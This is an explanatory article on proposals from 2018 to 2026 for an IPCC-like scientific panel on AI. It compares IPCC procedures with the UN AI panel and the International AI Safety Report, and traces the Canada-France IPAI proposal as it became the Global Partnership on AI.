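# Proposals for an intergovernmental scientific panel on AI, 2018 to 2026

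## What is an intergovernmental scientific panel, and why copy the climate one?

An intergovernmental scientific panel is a body through which states ask scientists what the existing research on a subject shows, and then formally accept the answer. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up in 1988. Since 2018, governments, company leaders, researchers and UN advisers have proposed a similar body for AI, usually modelled on the IPCC. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly established a scientific panel on AI, although its members are individual experts, not states.

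Such a body produces scientific assessments, which are structured expert judgements, written for policymakers, of what existing research shows. They involve no new research. UNEP's glossary entry *Environmental assessment* adds that the experts should state their level of confidence where they can, and should separate what is widely accepted from what is unknown or disputed. That separation is most of an assessment's value to ministers, who can find plenty of individual studies but have no good way to tell which ones the field accepts. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, divides the work into generating evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus. Writing before the UN panel existed, Bommasani found many sources of evidence on AI, few efforts to synthesise it and no real mechanism for forming a consensus.

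Others copy the IPCC because governments have used its work. States agreed the UN climate convention four years after the IPCC was founded, and the panel's reports have informed the negotiations ever since. Keating (2026) notes in *Q&A*, a Carbon Brief explainer, that the 2013 and 2014 reports have been credited with informing the Paris Agreement's temperature goal. Other environmental bodies, including the UN's biodiversity panel, IPBES, have already adopted the design. Whether it suits a field that moves as fast as AI is disputed.

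### Three kinds of body

People who ask for "an IPCC for AI" can mean quite different things by it.

The members of an intergovernmental panel are states. The IPCC has 195 of them, and according to an IPCC factsheet (2024), their representatives make the major decisions in plenary sessions. Scientists write the reports, but the states decide what the reports cover and whether to accept them.

The UN panel on AI is an expert panel appointed by states, with individuals as members. In *Statement by the Secretary-General*, Guterres describes 40 members whom the General Assembly appointed for three years and who serve in a personal capacity. They were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies. The members elect two co-chairs from among themselves under the panel's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). Governments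 influence the panel mainly by choosing its members.

An independent expert group answers to its own chair and authors. The clearest AI example is the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on general-purpose AI that grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies) each nominated someone to an advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) states that the experts had full discretion over the content. The word "independent" needs some care, because a government chose the chair and, according to IISD, a policy institute that covers UN affairs, the report's secretariat is inside the UK AI Security Institute.

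These bodies differ in how much control governments have over the wording. A government that dislikes a sentence in an IPCC summary can hold up the summary until the sentence changes, but it can only send a comment on the International AI Safety Report.

### How the IPCC makes a report

Before an IPCC report is written, experts at a scoping meeting draft an outline. Government representatives then decide whether to have the report and, if so, agree its scope, outline, schedule and budget. The IPCC (2013) sets out this process in its procedures, which it last amended that year.

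Delegates fight over the outline, even though it is only a list of chapter titles and bullet points. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, which draws on observation of plenary sessions between 2014 and 2022, describes resistance even to the words "fossil fuel", because oil-producing countries wanted attention elsewhere. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Delays and Disagreements* found that "maladaptation" (adaptation that backfires) had been removed from the outlines for the current reports, and that references to subsidies and the cost of inaction had been weakened or removed. These changes matter less than they may seem to, since authors keep a good deal of freedom in how they treat each topic, but they show that the pressure starts as early as the outline.

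Member governments elect a bureau, the panel's scientific leadership. The panel has three working groups, covering the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and cutting emissions. Authors work as volunteers. Governments and observer organisations nominate them, but the bureau of the relevant working group makes the selection, so a government cannot appoint its own scientists to a chapter. The bureau may also pick experts whom nobody nominated, based on their publications (IPCC factsheet on author selection, 2024).

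IPCC author teams work from existing literature, mainly peer-reviewed papers. They may also use government and industry reports, though the IPCC's *Preparing Reports* makes the teams responsible for checking the quality of such material. Outside experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Experts and governments then review the second draft and a first version of the summary for policymakers for at least eight weeks. Each government sends a single integrated set of comments. Review editors, who may not oversee a chapter they helped write, check that the authors have dealt with every comment, and the IPCC publishes the comments and replies when the report is complete. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency*, a 2025 study of how well politicians know the results, says the assessment reports involved 782 authors, 66,000 peer-reviewed articles and almost 200,000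 review comments.

In the last step, line-by-line approval, governments agree on each sentence of the summary. This usually takes a week in person and two weeks online. Delegates sit in alphabetical order by country, with the text on display and the changes tracked. The authors sit on a podium and judge whether each proposed change fits the underlying report. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak. If a few delegations object, they discuss it separately with the authors in an informal "huddle". If many object, the chair sets up a contact group, run jointly by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. If that fails, governments can record the disagreement in a footnote or the minutes, or agree to delete the passage.

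Some of the climate panel's procedures developed after its founding in 1988. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) recounts how John Houghton, a working group co-chair, brought a 40-page summary to an early approval session, where delegates contested every line, sometimes every word. That document became a technical summary, and a much shorter text replaced it. The panel then added line-by-line approval to its written rules in the early 1990s.

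Governments negotiate the summary of an IPCC report word by word, but they only "accept" the full report. This means that they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced without having gone through the wording, and the rulebook prescribes a cover line with the words "but not approved in detail". The chapters remain the responsibility of their authors. An intermediate procedure, "adoption", applies to the longer part of the synthesis report, which combines the working groups' findings. Governments go through that text section by section.

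A full cycle takes roughly five to seven years. Bommasani gives five, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* gives six to seven. The sixth cycle took longer, running from 2015 to 2023 according to the United Nations University. The seventh began in July 2023, and its synthesis report is due in 2029.

### What approval buys and what it costs

The main argument for government approval is that it gives governments ownership of the report. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had approved the latest report "and therefore have full ownership of its contents". A delegate who has agreed to a sentence in the IPCC should find it hard to dispute that sentence in climate negotiations a few months later. The IPCC (2024) also argues in its factsheet on approval that the process makes the summary clearer and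 more direct. De Pryck largely agrees, finding that most government comments improve the text and that some provide a needed "reality check" on abstract statements.

However, approving a report gives governments only limited ownership of it. After governments approved the 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States had a statement put into the meeting's record that approval did not mean endorsement of all the findings. At the climate conference later that year, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed "welcoming" the report. Governments that approve a summary concede only that it is a fair account of the science. They can still decline to welcome the report or act on it, so the usual claim that they cannot later disown what they approved is too strong.

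One drawback of government approval is its effect on the wording. In 2014 governments clashed over a graph of emissions by countries' income group and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked, because both touched on the negotiations then under way for the Paris Agreement. Some authors complained afterwards that they had produced a summary *by* policymakers. Authors also know roughly what governments will reject and may leave things out before anyone objects, which is harder to measure. But they have some leverage. De Pryck retells an account by the philosopher John Broome, an author on the synthesis report of the same cycle, in which governments were close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, and the delegates found a compromise the next day.

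The process also takes time, and a week in plenary is only a small part of it. For most of the current cycle, governments have been unable to agree when its three working group reports should appear. Some want all of them in 2028, in time for the "global stocktake", the Paris Agreement's periodic review of progress. Others say that developing countries need longer to review the drafts. Six in-person meetings in a row ended without a timetable. At a resumed online session on 4 December 2026, governments agreed a budget for 2027, which kept the work going, but deferred the timetable until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, a working group co-chair, told *Le Figaro* that the work could continue only "under very difficult conditions".

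That dispute is about scheduling and money, which states control as members, rather than line-by-line approval. An AI panel could drop line-by-line approval and still get stuck in the same way if its member states had to agree on every schedule.

### Seven design choices

Anyone who designs a panel has to decide at least seven things. *The Institutional Design of Scientific Advisory Boards on Climate Change*, a 2025 comparison of climate bodies, covers some of the same things under headings such as mandate, composition and capacity.

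1. Who belongs. The members can be states, individual experts, or some mixture that includes companies and civil society. The IPCC is open to every member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization.
2. Who appoints the experts. In the IPCC governments nominate and an elected bureau selects. The General Assembly appoints the UN panel on AI. For the International AI Safety Report, one government picked the chair.
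3. Who approves the text. This can be governments line by line, governments as a formality, or the authors alone.
4. What is in scope. A panel on AI might cover only the dangers of the most capable models, or it might take in economic and social effects and the benefits as well. Military uses are a further question, and the UN process confined itself to the non-military domain. Scope also includes whether the body may recommend anything. The IPCC may discuss the implications of different responses but does not tell policymakers which to choose, a rule that people shorten to "policy-relevant but not prescriptive".
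5. What the body publishes, and how fast. The UN panel has to report every year and can issue shorter thematic briefs in between. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the IPCC's long cycles pay for extensive review, so speed has a price in scrutiny.
6. What evidence the body can obtain. The IPCC can do its job from published work. Much of what a government would want to know about AI sits inside companies, and Bommasani notes that even basic facts, such as what people use the models for, remain scarce in public. A panel with no right to ask for such data can only assess what the companies and outside researchers choose to publish.
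7. Who pays. Governments fund the IPCC, and its budget came under heavy pressure after the United States withdrew, as Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) reported in March. A single sponsor can move faster than 195 members, but then the work depends on that sponsor's continued interest.

The choices constrain one another. If states are the members, they will expect some say over the text. Giving them that say takes time, which makes a yearly report harder to deliver.

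### The proposals, 2018 to 2025

- 2018: Canada and France propose an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (IPAI).
- June 2020: The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) launches in its place.
- 2023: Political leaders and researchers issue a run of calls and blueprints for an AI counterpart to the IPCC.
- October 2023: Mustafa Suleyman, Eric Schmidt and others propose an International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS).
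- November 2023: Governments at Bletchley Park agree on a State of the Science report, later the International AI Safety Report.
- September 2024: The UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, at work since October 2023, recommends an international scientific panel.
- 22 September 2024: UN member states commit themselves to create one, in the Global Digital Compact.
- 26 August 2025: The UN General Assembly establishes the panel by resolution 79/325, without a vote.

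## What did Canada and France propose in 2018?

The first proposal on that list, the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (IPAI), started in French domestic policy. On 29 March 2018 President Emmanuel Macron presented a national strategy called "AI for Humanity", with €1.5 billion of public money up to 2022. Axios' *Macron on how AI will shape the future, and threaten democracy* (2018) gives two of his motives. He wanted France in the "winner takes all" race with the United States and China, and thought AI could jeopardise democracy.

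The panel had a diplomatic purpose as well as a scientific one. Bertrand Pailhès, who coordinated France's AI strategy, described the strategy's aims at a parliamentary hearing in September 2019 (*Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle*, Assemblée nationale, 2019). They included keeping the economic value of AI in France and asserting a European ethical model in a field he thought was under political influence from Asia and commercial influence from North America. He put the panel, which had a new name by then, under ethics and called it the "GIEC de l'intelligence artificielle", GIEC being the French acronym for the IPCC.

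### From a study group to a panel

Canada held the G7 presidency in 2018. On 7 June, before that year's summit, it joined France in calling for an "international study group" on AI. Under Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, the group would consist of government experts and recognised experts from science, industry and civil society. It "must be able to work independently", and a small permanent structure would support it. A joint task force would report by the end of the year on how to set up the group and share the results within the G7.

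Macron proposed the most ambitious version of the idea that autumn. In *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron*, given to the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Paris on 12 November, Macron (2018) promised to use France's coming G7 presidency to create "an equivalent of the renowned IPCC" for AI. It would have a large scope and the support of the OECD on innovation and UNESCO on ethics. Leading AI specialists would meet in mid-2019 to lay the basis for what Macron called a scientific network. Most of the speech was about regulating the internet, for which Macron wanted a third model, different from the "Californian" one run by private companies and the Chinese one run by the state.

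Less than four weeks later, Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, and France's secretary of state for digital affairs, Mounir Mahjoubi, announced the panel's mandate at a G7 conference in Montreal, as McIntyre reported in *Canada and France plan an international panel for ethical AI* (2018). The mandate does not mention the IPCC, and neither do the June statement or the drafts that the two governments released in May 2019. The closest thing to a reference is the panel's French name, which is also the title of the French government's *Groupe international d’experts en intelligence artificielle*. It echoes the IPCC's French name, the *Groupe d'experts intergouvernemental sur l'évolution du climat*, but leaves out the word for "intergovernmental". French leaders described the plan as "an IPCC for AI", which could easily lead people to expect more than the documents promised.

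### What was in the mandate

The Prime Minister of Canada published the panel's brief mandate on 6 December 2018. The panel's mission would be to "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI", and the mandate based this on innovation and economic growth as well as on human rights, diversity and inclusion. This wording more or less takes adoption for granted. A scientific assessment of some use of AI would examine how well it works, what harm it does and how certain the evidence is, and the findings might be reasons not to adopt it. The word "responsible" leaves some room for such findings, but reporting them would have been awkward for a panel with this mission.

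The panel would produce reports and assessments "at the request of its members". The IPCC reviews its whole subject every few years, even when the findings are unwelcome, but a panel that works on request can skip any topic that all its members would prefer to avoid. It also has no series of reports on the same questions from which readers could see what has changed. The mandate does not define "member", so it is unclear whether a company could have asked for a report, or whether one government's request would have been enough.

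The scope was enormous. The panel would cover AI and its impacts "in a global and comprehensive manner" from six perspectives:

- progress in science and technology
- changes to the economy
- human rights
- society as a whole
- geopolitics
- cultural diversity

The mandate then lists eight illustrative themes: data collection and access, privacy, public trust, the uptake of AI, the future of work, law and governance, human rights, and fairness. Scientific and technological advances come first among the perspectives, but none of the themes is about what AI systems can do or how quickly they are improving, and none is specifically about safety. The IPCC, by contrast, has a working group for the physical science. Canada and France seem to have thought of AI mainly as a set of products that were about to spread through society and would need good rules and public trust. That was a reasonable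 view of much of the AI in use in 2018, but it would have given the panel little reason to track the technology itself.

The mandate also provided for working groups "to, among other things, share information", but it did not assign them to write an assessment.

### The drafts of May 2019

Canada and France published more detail on 16 May 2019, after a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris. Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union had expressed interest, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). Canada and France planned to launch the panel at the G7 summit in Biarritz later that year. Together with the founders, the list included every G7 country except the United States, which opposed the panel. China was also absent, so the body that would assess AI for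 the world lacked the two countries with the largest AI companies.

The conditions for joining the panel came close to excluding China. The Government of Canada's draft *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) listed ten shared values that participating countries would commit to. Most of them, such as transparency, sustainable development and closing digital divides, would have troubled few governments. But participants would also have had to promote and protect democratic institutions, the free market and the freedom of the press. The IPCC has no such requirement. Saudi Arabia and the United States can both belong to it because members commit to a procedure, whatever their politics. A declaration of values makes sense for an alliance, but in a scientific body it keeps out researchers and data for reasons unrelated to the science.

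A separate fact sheet, the Government of Canada's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), set out the draft structure. An annual high-level meeting would set the strategic direction. A steering committee of states, industry, scientists and civil society would meet two or three times a year and oversee the work together with the participating countries. A large expert meeting, the "Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary", would take place once a year "to produce report". The table compares these drafts and the mandate on the seven design choices.

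| Choice | IPCC | IPAI, as drafted by May 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who belongs | States; any UN or World Meteorological Organization member can join | Countries that accept the shared values, with industry, scientists and civil society on the steering committee |
| Who appoints the experts | Governments nominate, an elected bureau selects | Open |
| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | Open; the panel "will adopt reports" |
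| Scope | Climate science, impacts and responses, without recommendations | All of AI and its impacts, with guidance on policy |
| Output and speed | Assessments every five to seven years, special reports in between | Reports on request, plus a yearly expert meeting that produces one |
| Evidence | Mostly published research | Its own analysis, plus work by governments and international bodies; no stated right to company data |
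| Who pays | Governments | Open |

Some of the cells may be open because these were still drafts for discussion. The declaration refers to separate terms of reference, which could have settled who appointed the experts and who paid. The two governments also planned to review the declaration and the governance structure within three years of the launch. After a year of work, however, they had listed ten values but had not yet written down how an expert would join the panel.

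The IPAI resembled the IPCC mostly in outward form: international experts, working groups, a secretariat, and reports for policymakers that drew partly on existing work. It lacked the procedures that make an IPCC report hard to dismiss, including rounds of outside review, review editors, and an agreed way to settle disputed findings. A plenary that met once a year could hardly have written a serious assessment at the meeting, so the working groups would have had to draft it, under rules that nobody had yet proposed.

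Oddly, participating countries would also "commit to consider and advance" the IPAI's observations and conclusions, even though they had no defined procedure for agreeing on them. IPCC governments, by contrast, negotiate every sentence of the summary but don't promise to act on it. I doubt the IPAI's arrangement would have lasted, because a finance ministry bound to advance a finding on job losses would soon have asked to see the draft.

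The panel's promotional aim, already visible in its mission, became explicit in May. The Government of Canada fact sheet listed "showcase key achievements in AI" as the panel's first deliverable, ahead of reports on AI developments and specific issues. Governments with new AI strategies, as Canada and France both had, normally want to promote their achievements. But giving the same body the job of assessing AI is a problem, because readers of a favourable report would have had to wonder whether it was meant as assessment or promotion.

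The requirement of independence also shrank. In June 2018 it applied to the expert group, but the December mandate omits it. In May 2019 Canada's fact sheet applies it to the secretariat, whose job was administrative. The French government's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a nearly identical fact sheet, doesn't describe the secretariat as independent. The press releases differ too. In the Canadian one, Cédric O, who had succeeded Mahjoubi, calls for "an international platform", while in the French government's *Canada and France work with international community to support the responsible use* (2019) he calls for "an international expertise". These differences could easily be accidents of translation, but the drafts never made it quite clear whether the IPAI would bring people together or provide expert answers.

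### Two fuller ideas

Others took the comparison with the IPCC more literally. In December 2018, the same month as the mandate, Nicolas Miailhe of the think tank The Future Society wrote an article for the United Nations University arguing that a panel on AI should be *intergovernmental*, a word that Canada and France had left out.

The following October, three members of foraus, a Swiss foreign policy think tank, urged Switzerland to support a scientific panel inside the UN, open to all countries (Kohler, Oberholzer and Zahn, 2019). Their paper, *Making Sense of Artificial Intelligence*, answered most of the questions the IPAI drafts had left open. Governments would nominate the scientists, as in the IPCC. Companies and civil society could observe and submit material to the working groups, but could not vote on the final reports. The IPAI offered them a much larger role, with seats on its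 steering committee.

The panel's main purpose would be to reduce uncertainty about the speed, causes and large-scale effects of progress in AI. It would have three working groups. The first would monitor and forecast what AI can do, the second would study its effects on society, and the third would review how well policies were working. The IPAI had no equivalent of the first group. Kohler and colleagues argued that it was needed because no institution was continually tracking even how much computing capacity the world had and where it was. They wanted member countries to report regularly on a list of technical and social indicators, and noted that civil society could publish "shadow reports" where the official ones were unreliable. This would only partly solve the evidence problem, because companies held much of the important information, and a government can only report what it knows or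 can compel them to disclose.

Like the IPCC, the panel would do no original research, which Kohler and colleagues thought would become slow and political in a body with so many members. They suggested a separate, leaner UN research organisation that could also act as a helpdesk for governments without AI expertise. They proposed a public consultation, with full participation by civil society, to decide which long-term future with AI people should want, rather than leaving that question to the scientists. This division is sensible because people did not agree on the goal for AI. Climate scientists can describe a danger without first settling the goal, since almost everyone prefers less global warming.

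Canada and France's proposal differed most from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in its voting rules. Each country would have one vote, and a qualified majority, meaning some threshold above half, could pass a report. They argued that consensus lets a few fairly minor countries block findings they dislike, and that a large AI panel bound by it would end up publishing only what nobody objected to. They also cited research that blamed the IPCC's consensus approach for too little attention to weak signals of catastrophe and to matters on which scientists disagree.

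I think Kohler and colleagues were right about the problem, but their solution is less convincing. A state that has lost a vote doesn't face the pressure that comes from having agreed to a text. If the outvoted states included the United States or China, the report would have passed, but the countries that mattered most could have ignored it. Kohler and colleagues partly recognized this and rejected a simple majority because it might weaken the report's authority and put off large powers, but they gave no figure for the higher threshold. They also suggested setting out scientific disputes openly in the report instead of waiting for agreement, which addresses the same problem without asking diplomats to vote on the science.

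They proposed assessment cycles of less than five years, special reports when something unexpected happened, and a working group to look for early warning signs of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change society on a very large scale. This was a fast schedule for 2019. In the survey they cited, AI researchers estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at all tasks in 40 to 45 years.

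### What a UN base would have changed

The most obvious change is who could join. A body open to every UN member could not have asked for a commitment to the free market, so it would have had to drop the declaration of values or make it much vaguer. China could then have joined, and there were signs that it might have wanted to. Kohler and colleagues noted that leading Chinese universities and companies had endorsed a set of AI principles in 2019 that closely matched Western ones. They expected a global panel to get better data from individual countries and to have more authority.

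They also had evidence that countries may reject rules they didn't help write. Brazil, India and China all refused to join the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, partly because they had no hand in designing it. A scientific report, unlike a treaty, binds nobody. But if the report is meant to provide the basis for a treaty, as the IPCC's first one did, countries left out of writing it can start to resent the process before treaty negotiations begin.

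Developing countries would have gained the most from a UN panel. The G7 consists of rich states, and India was the only developing country among those interested in May 2019. Kohler and colleagues pointed to concerns that such a group might treat as secondary, such as whether automation would close off cheap manufacturing as a route out of poverty. But a seat on a UN panel would have been of little use to governments that could not afford to send anyone. In the early IPCC, travel grants and training for smaller economies took about half the budget. A UN panel on AI would have needed similar funding from rich countries, some of which were also being asked to give up the control that a smaller group offered them.

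Basing the panel at the UN would probably not have won over the United States. Kohler and colleagues describe a long-standing split over internet governance. The United States and the technology companies favour a decentralised and largely non-governmental approach, while China and Russia want governments in charge. Moving the panel to the UN would have brought it closer to the Chinese and Russian position. But an American refusal would have mattered less there. The G7 works by agreement among seven governments, so any one of them can stop a launch, whereas the UN General Assembly can create a body by majority vote. The panel could then have existed without American support, though it would have been assessing a technology whose leading companies were mostly American.

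Kohler and colleagues' first option was to bring the Franco-Canadian project into the UN rather than create a new institution. They advised Switzerland to offer Geneva, which already housed the IPCC's secretariat, as the seat of the new one. This advice served Swiss interests as well as the case for a global panel. But Canada had already announced a centre of expertise in Montreal to support the project's work in September 2019, the month before their paper came out.

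## Why did the proposed panel become the Global Partnership on AI?

The project had already been renamed when Canada announced the centre in September 2019. On 26 August, at the end of their summit in Biarritz, the G7 leaders acknowledged "the Global Partnership on AI, an initiative proposed by Canada and France" in the *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019). The leaders of Australia, Chile, India and South Africa also joined the strategy. Canadian and French drafts had still used the name International Panel on Artificial Intelligence in mid-May, so the name changed within about three months.

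### Biarritz and the autumn of 2019

In the French text of the G7 strategy, the leaders only "take note" ("prenons note") of the Partnership, and they do so in the same sentence as "other related initiatives". Diplomats use "take note" to avoid either approving or rejecting something. Donald Trump was one of those leaders, and the White House later listed the strategy among its international documents on AI. The United States had therefore accepted a text containing the new name nine months before it agreed to join the Partnership.

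The strategy also involved the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The leaders welcomed its willingness to support their work on AI in line with the OECD Recommendation on AI. The Recommendation dates from May 2019, the same month as the drafts for the panel. It contains the OECD AI Principles, which consist of five values for the responsible use of AI and five recommendations on policy and international cooperation. More than 40 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the principles by early 2020.

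Canada and France continued their preparations. Canada's federal government committed C$10 million over five years to the Montreal centre and Quebec added C$5 million, according to the *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (Byrd, 2020). The meeting of AI specialists that Macron had promised for mid-2019 took place in Paris at the end of October, with about 450 participants from 24 countries. One of its organisers, the roboticist Malik Ghallab, told CNRS Le Journal in *Un forum mondial pour une intelligence artificielle responsable* that the IPCC had inspired the Partnership but that the Partnership would probably work differently. He described a council of member countries, a steering committee, working groups, a yearly plenary and a permanent secretariat that would rely on a body such as the OECD.

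Macron confirmed the main parts at the same event. According to the French launch statement, which appears in FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, he announced that month a secretariat at the OECD and centres of expertise in Paris and Montreal. He said the goal was "to foster debate and hopefully reach a consensus on key issues". A year earlier he had promised an equivalent of the IPCC. He still hoped for consensus, but now through debate among governments, researchers and companies, and he did not mention a review of the evidence.

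By mid-November the plan had four working groups, according to Science|Business' *France and Canada move forward with plans for global AI expert council* (2019). They covered responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. None was assigned to track what AI systems could do, although Kohler and colleagues had wanted a whole working group for that. The same four groups appear in the founding statement seven months later.

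Accounts differ on who was negotiating. Ghallab spoke of representatives of the G7 countries and other partners, but Science|Business found that the talks had mainly involved French and Canadian officials. Koichi Akaishi, Japan's vice minister for innovation policy, said his government was "not yet" taking part because the idea was "not so clear for us at the moment". He thought UNESCO, with members all over the world, might be a useful place for the discussion.

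### "A common consensus but for one country"

In January 2020 WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* reported that every G7 member was on board except the United States, which had just taken over the group's presidency. A Canadian government spokesperson said that the other six and several more countries were meeting every two weeks and hoped to launch in "early 2020". Japan had not been on board two months earlier, so either it had changed its position or being on board committed a government to little. Cédric O, the French digital minister, had raised the matter in Washington in December with Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer. "There is a common consensus but for one country," O said afterwards.

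Lynne Parker, Kratsios's deputy, told WIRED she worried that the group "could be too heavy-handed", and said it would be unethical to "squash down" AI to the point where people did not want to use it. She also expected the group to duplicate the work of the OECD, which already had a network of AI experts and a set of principles that she considered not too restrictive.

The concern about duplication was justified, because the OECD was about to open an online observatory of national AI policies. Canada and France could answer only that the Partnership would complement this work and get some of its support from the OECD. Parker's worry about heavy-handedness is harder to assess, because the Partnership's advice would not have been binding and it would have had no means of regulating companies. But non-binding advice can still have influence, as the OECD Principles did when the G20 based its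 own principles on them within weeks. The European Commission was preparing its AI policy at the time, and Biometric Update's *U.S. pushes back against international AI regulation efforts* recounts that the White House's science office was urging Europe to avoid "heavy handed innovation-killing models". The practical worry was probably that an international expert body that leaned towards the European view would make this argument harder for Washington to win.

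O's reply, given to an American magazine, did not help much, because he said the point was common rules, which was more or less what Parker feared. He sympathised with American concern about slowing down the country's companies, but pointed to China's use of facial recognition and other technologies to strengthen its security apparatus. He argued that anyone who did not want the Chinese model in western countries would "need to set up some rules that must be common". The IPCC sets no rules, and O could have said that an AI version would set none either.

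### The American reversal

Kratsios announced the change of position in the *Wall Street Journal* on 27 May 2020. The opening of his article, which survives as the White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), accuses authoritarian governments of twisting AI to violate rights. It gives examples from the pandemic, when China was reportedly using AI to find and punish critics of its response, and colour codes to decide who could go out. The next day, the G7 science and technology ministers agreed to launch the Partnership "with an initial focus that includes responding to and recovering from COVID-19" (G7, 2020).

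In interviews that week, Kratsios acknowledged that the Trump administration was generally sceptical of multilateral agreements but called this one important as a check on China's approach, according to *US will join G7 artificial intelligence pact, citing threat from China*, a Bloomberg report in the South China Morning Post. He also complained to the Associated Press that Chinese companies were trying to shape UN standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

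Competition with China can't fully explain why the administration joined, because it was already worried about China when it refused to join. In January, O had cited that competition to argue for the Partnership. The White House's science office cited it the same month to argue against the Partnership, saying that the best way to counter authoritarian uses of AI was to keep America and its partners the "global hubs of innovation".

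Three other things had changed by May. The pandemic gave the Partnership a first task that no member was likely to oppose. The United States held the G7 presidency, which Kratsios described as an opportunity to shape how AI developed. It would have been awkward to chair the G7 while boycotting a project that the other six members supported. The terms of the Partnership had also changed. In the Associated Press's *US Joins International AI Panel*, Kratsios credits negotiations over the past year and changes to the Partnership's scope. He stressed that the Partnership "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body", a point that he said had taken a lot of effort to establish.

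Kratsios had an interest in making the concession sound large, because he was defending a change of position. None of the public drafts had given the panel power to set standards. But he seems to have meant the condition sincerely. SpaceDaily reported that in February 2026, while leading the American delegation to a summit in New Delhi, he said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI.

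Kratsios's phrase "over the past year", used in May 2020, goes back to May 2019, when Canada and France released their drafts. If he was right, the United States was already bargaining over the design while it was officially outside the project, and the changes made in the summer of 2019 could have been partly for its benefit.

### What was different at the launch

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) launched on 15 June 2020 with 15 founding members: the G7 countries, Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea and the European Union. GPAI's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) sets out their terms. The last column of the table gives the date by which each change was public, which helps in judging who caused it.

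| | IPAI, December 2018 to May 2019 | GPAI, June 2020 | Public by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name | International Panel | Global Partnership | August 2019 |
| Host | An independent secretariat | A secretariat at the OECD, with centres in Montreal and Paris | October 2019 |
| Topics | Six perspectives and eight themes | Four working groups, with COVID-19 as an early priority | November 2019 (groups); May 2020 (COVID-19) |
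| Shared basis | Ten values, including the free market and a free press | Human rights and democratic values "as elaborated in the OECD Recommendation on AI" | June 2020, though the Biarritz text already cites the Recommendation |
| Task | Reports and assessments at members' request, and guidance on policy | Research and applied projects to "bridge the gap between theory and practice" | June 2020 |
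| What members do with the results | "Consider and advance" them | No commitment in the founding statement | June 2020 |

GPAI's founders kept most of the wording of the 2018 mandate but replaced "adoption" with "development and use", which is slightly better for a body that might have to report unfavorable findings about AI.

The change of task matters most. Applied projects produce worthwhile things, such as datasets or tools for checking AI systems, but even many of them together do not amount to a scientific assessment, because nobody has to review the whole literature or say where the evidence conflicts. The centres were to support practical projects "undertaken or assessed" by the experts, but those assessments would cover only the projects, whereas the IPAI's experts would have assessed AI and its effects.

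The shared basis may have changed because, by 2020, the OECD Recommendation offered a ready-made set of values that the United States had already endorsed, so using it avoided a new negotiation. Adopting the Recommendation also removed the explicit commitment to the free market, which on paper made the Partnership easier to join for countries that did not share that commitment. The G20, which includes China, had endorsed principles based on the OECD's in June 2019. In practice, China was no closer to joining, because Kratsios had just presented GPAI as a coalition of democracies against it.

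The OECD (2020) said on the day of the launch that it would be a permanent observer on GPAI's governing bodies and that its experts would take part in the working groups, so its role went beyond providing office space. GPAI's scientific and technical work would strengthen the evidence for the OECD's policy analysis, with GPAI supplying material and the OECD drawing the policy conclusions.

### Was it the link with the climate panel?

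Andrew Wyckoff writes in Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) that American membership led to the change of name, because the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC or climate change. Wyckoff ran the OECD's science, technology and innovation department in 2019, when the OECD was preparing to host the secretariat.

Wyckoff's order of events is wrong, though the motive is plausible, since Trump had announced in 2017 that he would take the United States out of the Paris Agreement. The new name was already in the text that Trump and the other leaders agreed at Biarritz in August 2019, and WIRED reported it in January 2020 in an article about the American refusal to join. The United States joined in May 2020, so its membership can't have led to the new name. Wyckoff also writes that Canada and France proposed the "IPAI" to the leaders at Biarritz, but the leaders'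 own text calls it the Global Partnership. He also dates the Canadian and French presidencies of the G7 a year too early (they were in 2018 and 2019, respectively).

Someone recalling events five years later could easily make these mistakes, and they don't show that he is wrong about the motive. His account makes sense if Canada and France offered the name change in advance as a concession. They needed all seven leaders at Biarritz to accept a sentence about their project, and dropping the word "panel" would have been an easy way to get Trump's agreement. This explanation also fits Kratsios's remark that the negotiations had lasted a year.

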